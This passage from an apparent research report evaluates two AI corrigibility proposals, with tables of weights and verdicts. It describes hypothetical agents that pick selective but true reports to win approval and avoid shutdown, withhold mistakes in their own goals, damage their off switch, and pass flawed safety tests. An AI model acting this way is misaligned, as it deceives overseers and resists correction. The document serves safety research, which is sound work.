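Nayebi extends the results to games with many rounds and to agents that create other agents. In these settings, the guarantee that people benefit becomes very weak, because it requires the agent's expected task reward to be at least B in every round, and B is the maximum possible. Even then, the formula allows no error.

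Neither version of the proposal reports any experiments. In 2025 Nayebi described the framework as implementable and suggested ways to measure each goal in current language models. In the 2026 version, Nayebi is more cautious and says the results are not a turnkey solution for such models.

### Judging the ranked goals

**Derivation.** Nayebi argues for separate goals by proving that no single reward function can satisfy all five desiderata in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can replace all its future rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. But a weighted sum of five goals is also a single reward function. Nayebi answers that the gaps between the weights let the safety goals dominate the task. But an agent willing to replace its rewards would still do so for a large enough constant, so the gaps don't resolve the problem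 raised by the proof.

The proposal has better independent support. The agent follows ordinary expected utility theory, which lets designers give it any goals they like, and people would want an assistant to be truthful and cautious even if it had no off switch. Deference has less of this support, because the agent waits mainly because its designers reward waiting more than anything else. Like the naive combination of U_N and U_S, the proposal passes because designers are free to choose what the agent wants.

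**Hand-tuning.** For a single decision, the designers can make the weight on deference as large as they like, so they don't have to balance it precisely. When the agent also cares about later rounds, Nayebi's proof requires each safety margin to exceed anything those rounds could contribute, and that contribution grows with the weights. A larger weight on deference therefore widens one margin but makes the other requirements harder to meet.

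The table keeps the other four weights from the example and shows which weights on deference satisfy the proof. The discount factor is how much the agent values a reward in the next round compared with the same reward now.

| Discount factor | Weights on deference that satisfy the proof |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 177 to 627 |
| 0.08 | About 195 to 259 |
| 0.09 | None |

Choosing other weights doesn't help much. The margin for low impact can't exceed α₄, and the first four weights add up to more than 4α₄, so the discount factor has to be below 1/9. Nayebi's limit of 1/3 for the most favourable case is too high because the first three weights must rise whenever α₄ does. By comparison, the original goals in Hudson's gridworlds had a discount factor of 0.95.

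For larger discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping rewards (capping their size). Clipping the task reward can't solve the problem, because the limit of 1/9 applies even when that reward is zero. Nayebi also says that adjusting the gaps automatically would reduce "manual tuning".

The minimum α₄ also depends on the smallest impact penalty, c. If c is 0.01 instead of 1, α₄ has to exceed 200 instead of 2. The 2026 version suggests rounding impacts up to fixed steps or ignoring those below a threshold, but somebody has to choose the step or the threshold. The proposal passes this test for one isolated decision but fails it for an agent that plans ahead.

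**Reflective stability.** Deference is one of the agent's own goals, so the agent has a reason to keep it. With a discount factor of 0.05, the agent would lose 0.05 × 400 = 20 in the next round alone if it rewrote itself to act without approval, and no improvement at its task could make up for that loss.

The guarantee for new agents is less well supported. Nayebi defines the creation of an agent so that the new one inherits all five goals, which assumes what this test is meant to check. It is hard to see how a simple crane program could inherit a concern for truthfulness.

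Nayebi later added an impact penalty for changes to the agent's own goals. The penalty compares what happens with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the agent gains nothing by blocking a correction that people were already going to make. But the agent would incur the penalty if it reported a mistake in its goals and people corrected the mistake only because of the report, so it has a reason not to report such mistakes. The proposal passes for shutdown if every new agent inherits the goals, but it is weaker on other kinds of correction.

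**Unforeseen situations.** Nayebi's abstract describes goals learned to within a certain mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorems limit the largest error over every possible history. A system with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong in a rare situation, and unforeseen situations are likely to be rare.

Errors also matter much more in longer games. With the same errors and margins, the proof's upper bound on the chance of failure is more than 400 million times as large for ten rounds as for one, even at a discount factor of 1/9.

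The single-decision proof also assumes that waiting leaves the off switch intact. But the agent carries out an action once a human approves it, and that action may damage the switch. With the example weights, making the switch one percentage point less reliable lowers the agent's score by about 1, while the task could add up to 2. The agent may therefore propose such an action unless the impact penalty also covers the damage.

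Testing finished agents offers limited protection. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. A program can check a limited number of steps, but an agent counts as safe under the procedure in the proof if its estimated failure rate is below a quarter, so an agent that failed in one run out of ten could pass. The proposal fails the fourth test because its guarantee depends on accurate measurements in situations the designers did not foresee.

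There is no known published counterexample to the proposal, although Nayebi anticipates a few, such as an agent that misleads people without saying anything false. Nayebi replies that the low-impact goal would block true statements that steer people toward irreversible outcomes.

The remaining case is reversible outcomes, for which this report offers another new counterexample. The agent wants approval for a reversible plan worth 1 if it goes ahead and 0 if the human switches the agent off. A complete report would give it a 20% chance of approval, and a selective but entirely true report would give it 90%. If both reports score equally on the four safety goals, the agent sends the selective one, because its expected task value is 0.9 rather than 0.2.

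This is consistent with Nayebi's proof, in which the agent first satisfies the safety goals and then chooses the true message with the highest expected task reward, taking into account how the human will respond. Nayebi points out that the agent has no such choice if only one message has the minimum impact. But the 2026 version's suggested impact measure for shutdown depends on whether anything outside the agent could still switch it off, not on how likely that is, so persuading the human not to switch it off leaves the measure unchanged.

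Over several rounds, the reward for deference strengthens this incentive to avoid being switched off, because the agent must stay on to keep earning it. The agent earns 200 in each round that it waits and, by the formula, nothing for deference once it is off. At a discount factor of 0.05, staying on is worth about 10.5 in future deference rewards, roughly ten times the largest task reward.

Designers could remove this second incentive by continuing to count the deference reward after shutdown. But the underlying cause would remain, because the agent would still choose its messages for their effect on the human's decision. The proposal fails if selecting true statements to win approval counts as manipulation.

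### The ten verdicts

| Test | Corrigibility transformation | Ranked goals |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Fails, if neutrality about updates needs a reason of its own | Passes, if designers may choose an agent's goals freely |
| No hand-tuning | Passes, if disrupting updates always costs more than the agent's forecasting errors | Fails, if the agent gives later rounds more than a small weight |
| Reflective stability | Passes, if removing the fix always costs the original goal something and designers can list every incorrigible helper | Passes for shutdown, if every new agent inherits all five goals |
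| Unforeseen situations | Passes, if no useful action damages the update channel | Fails, if the learned goals may be badly wrong in rare situations |
| Counterexamples | Passes, if designers can value refusal as though nobody would react to it | Fails, if winning approval with selected truths is manipulation |

Careful judges could disagree most about derivation. A strict judge might fail both proposals, arguing that a theory that permits any goal gives no particular support to deference. A lenient judge might pass both, because an agent can still maximise Hudson's transformed reward in the ordinary way.

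They could also disagree about hand-tuning. If an assistant asks for approval once and then stops, only the results for a single decision may matter, and the ranked goals would pass.

The verdicts on counterexamples depend on what each judge thinks the proposals were meant to guarantee. I think an agent facing a power cut after a refusal counts as a counterexample to the transformation, since people who meet a refusal are quite likely to cut the power. Someone could exclude this case because Hudson assumes that refusing carries no penalty, but the formal proof doesn't need that assumption. The selective report is a closer call. Human advisers choose which true things to mention all the time, and a judge who regards this as ordinary advice would pass the ranked goals. The case for failing them is stronger when the agent leaves out facts that would have led someone to switch it off.
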